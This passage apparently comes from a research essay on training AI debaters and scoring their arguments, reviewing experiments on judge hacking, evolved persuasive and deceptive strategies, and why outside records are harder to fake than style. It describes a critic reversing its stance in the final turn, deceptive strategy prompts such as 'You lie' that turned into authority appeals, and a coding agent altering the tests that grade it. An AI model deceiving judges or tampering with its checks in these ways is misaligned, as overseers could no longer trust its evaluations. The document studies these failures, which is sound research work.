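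Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a similar split from a smaller experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Solutions to mathematics problems improved during debate training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A log of each side's commitments would expose this reversal, as would cross-examination, but exposing it helps only if the judge acts on it.

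It is unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn gave no benefit over the baseline. Gould, Martin and colleagues (*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, 2026) found that improving both sides worked about as well as improving the solver against a fixed critic. But instead of retraining the models, they generated several responses and kept the best, which puts less pressure on the judge's weaknesses than training does.

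Reedi and colleagues compared two goals for improving debate strategies. They started with 35 short instructions in seven categories, including rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they kept the more successful half in most categories and had a language model write new variants. In one version of the experiment, success meant persuading a judge who had not read the story under debate. In the other, it meant that the two debaters together led the judge to the right answer.

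Strategies selected for persuasion often carried over better to new questions than strategies selected for truth. The gap between their scores on old and new questions was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller, but that figure comes from the smallest model and a training set of only three questions. With 100 questions, the two kinds of strategy differed much less, and for one of the three models the strategies selected for truth carried over better. In one example, more persuasive strategies also led the judge to more correct answers.

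But in another run, which Reedi and colleagues plot round by round, the deceptive strategies overtook the rational ones in the last two rounds. The deceptive strategies began with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". By the end, the published examples told the debater to present itself as the leading expert, cite specific achievements and stress the consensus among authorities. A judge who looked for support from accepted knowledge might mistake such an argument for a principled one. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimize for persuasion alone.

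Together, these experiments favor training with an opponent over training against a judge alone, at least for first answers to questions that have a definite answer. None of them rewarded models for principled repairs, so the effect of doing so is unknown. Until someone tests it, developers would be wise to keep the score out of training and use it only to audit finished models. They would also have to repeat the validation for each new model, because discarding models that score badly can still create indirect pressure to score well.

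### Why outside evidence is harder to fake

A model controls every word of its argument, so it can satisfy any criterion that depends only on the words, but it doesn't control what happened to the image host in March. A judge who scored only style would have to give the two shops' models the same mark.

To pass a check against records, a false claim must also match them in detail. Suppose a model invents an outage and has to name the day it began within a two-week period. It has a 1 in 14 chance of guessing correctly, and a 1 in 2,744 chance of getting three such guesses right. By contrast, a trick that impresses a judge can work every time. Kenton and colleagues found that when they trained on fewer problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical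 skills are more specific to the question.

As with any novel prediction, this advantage depends on the model committing to details before it sees the log. It also depends on the model being unable to write to the log. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a similar example of a coding agent that alters the tests used to grade it. The judge should therefore keep the log where the model cannot access it.

Someone also has to interpret the records. Huang and colleagues examined POPPER's failures and found that the most common cause was a misread p-value (36%), while in another 17% the test did not bear on the hypothesis as intended. A debater could encourage both kinds of mistake. For a claim such as "lying is always wrong," there may be no record to consult, so a model trained against the score would have to meet only the criteria it can satisfy with words.
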